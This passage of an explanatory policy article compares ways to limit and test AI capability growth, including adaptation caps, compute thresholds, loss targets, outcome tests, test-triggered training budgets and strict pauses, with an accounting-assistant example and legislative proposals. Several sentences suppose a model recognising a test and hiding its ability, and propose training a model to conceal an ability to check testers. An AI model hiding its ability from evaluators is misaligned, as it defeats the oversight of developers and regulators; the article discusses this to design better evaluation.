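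The company would then need about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of detection, a fifth as many as with separate samples. The size of this reduction depends on how many answers change. More answers will change if the model is inconsistent from one run to the next, so the company should average several attempts per question.

If the company reuses the same questions every month, the engineers may start to tune the assistant to them, or the answers may end up in its memory. The company can avoid this by keeping a complete copy of the old assistant, including its notes and scaffold, and giving both versions the same new questions each time, though it then has to pay for twice as many runs.

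Researchers who study the pace of AI progress also have trouble with small samples. For one of its benchmarks, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it had little statistical power to detect an acceleration.

### The measures side by side

The table compares the main options on the four criteria for a good proxy.

| Measure | Known before the change | Easy for outsiders to check | Tied to ability | Hard to stay within the limit while ability grows |
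|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on adaptation (learning rate, steps, memory, context) | Yes | Only with access to code, logs and files | Weakly, and differently for each model | No: better data, short notes and retries all get around them |
| Training compute of a new model | Yes, as an estimate | Partly, through records of chips and power | Fairly well among models of one period | Partly: better algorithms and inference weaken it |
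| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | With a shared text and token probabilities | Well for pretraining, but it omits later gains | No: reinforcement learning raises ability without lowering it |
| Outcome test | No | With access to the system, at a high cost | Directly, for the tasks tested | Yes, unless the developer or model hides ability |

Outcome tests do best on the two criteria where caps on adaptation do worst, but they do poorly on the first criterion. A regulator deciding whether to approve a training job can't use test results, because the model doesn't exist yet. Once the model is trained, test results can help the regulator judge whether it is dangerous, while knowing that it took 800 training steps helps little. A rule can use both kinds of measure, since they inform different decisions.

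### An input threshold that triggers a test

Heim and Koessler recommend this combination for training compute, and a U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, has the same structure. According to the legislative tracker Congress Docket, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and is meant to base regulatory decisions on empirical testing. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve.

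For the accounting company, the trigger could be 1,000 gradient steps since the last full test. This trigger suits an operator that updates its system often, keeps good logs and can't run a full test after every update. Because retries and notes don't count toward the trigger, the company would also have to test on a fixed schedule and after any change to the scaffold.

The argument for a trigger is weakest when tests are unreliable. If a model can recognise a test and hide its ability, an accurate trigger only produces a misleading result sooner.

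### A test result that sets the next input budget

The company could also use each test result to set how many training steps it takes before the next test, taking many if the assistant is far below a dangerous level of some ability and only a few if it is close.

It is difficult to convert a gap in ability into a number of training steps. Past averages are a poor guide, because a few well-chosen examples can have more effect than months of ordinary training. A safer method is to deliberately train a copy to be dangerous. Suppose the company worries that the assistant could talk clients into bad investments. In a simulation, 10% of clients accept its bad advice, and the company has set the limit at 20%. Its engineers fine-tune a copy on the most persuasive sales conversations they can find. The copy persuades 16% of clients after 400 steps and 25% after 1,000. With a three-point margin for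 noise, the company can approve 400 steps of ordinary training but not 1,000.

The budget holds only for that base model, scaffold and test, and someone with better data might do more damage in 400 steps than the engineers did. The method also means building a worse version on purpose. An accounting firm's supplier can do this safely in a simulation, but a laboratory studying hacking may not be able to. The method makes most sense for a company with skilled engineers, a product that changes often and a short list of known dangers.

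Existing safety policies have a related structure. Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each indicator of risk with an indicator of protection, so that when a test score reaches one threshold, safeguards such as security have to reach another. They also recommend safety margins, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a pause if the company cannot provide the required protection. An input budget would add a smaller response before the pause. Even without this addition, most companies' policies fall far short of the criteria, with a median score of 18%. Many use phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to predict what a company will do when a score reaches a threshold.

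### A strict cap where testing is impossible

Some operators can't run a useful test. A two-person firm may have no test questions and nobody to write them. A system that changes every few minutes will have changed again before the results arrive. Some tests are too dangerous to run, and sometimes nobody knows which ability to look for.

For the small firm, the cap should be zero. The firm can freeze the weights and the scaffold and erase the memory after each session, so that the supplier's last test still applies to the system in use. A low but nonzero cap protects it much less, because a small update may change the assistant considerably and the firm can't detect the change. Freezing also suits safety-related equipment, where the operator loses little by waiting for the next approved version. Freezing is a poor choice for an assistant that needs to remember its clients to be useful.

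Supporters of strict caps on the most advanced models also cite this inability to test. MIRI's draft treaty sets a ceiling on training compute, and Pachocki's proposal would halt pretraining at an agreed loss because models trained further may have dangerous abilities that nobody tests for today. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced development until a federal agency has a process for reviewing models. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause in one country without an international agreement, because developers elsewhere could continue. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the bill's sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

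A strict cap like this also needs a condition for lifting it. Pachocki would require progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, whereas the bill's pause would end once the agency had rules and a review process. The agency could meet the bill's condition with tests that models can detect or that have become too easy for them, so the bill would be stronger if it also required evidence that the tests work. For instance, the agency could train a model to hide a known ability and check whether testers can find it without being told what it is.
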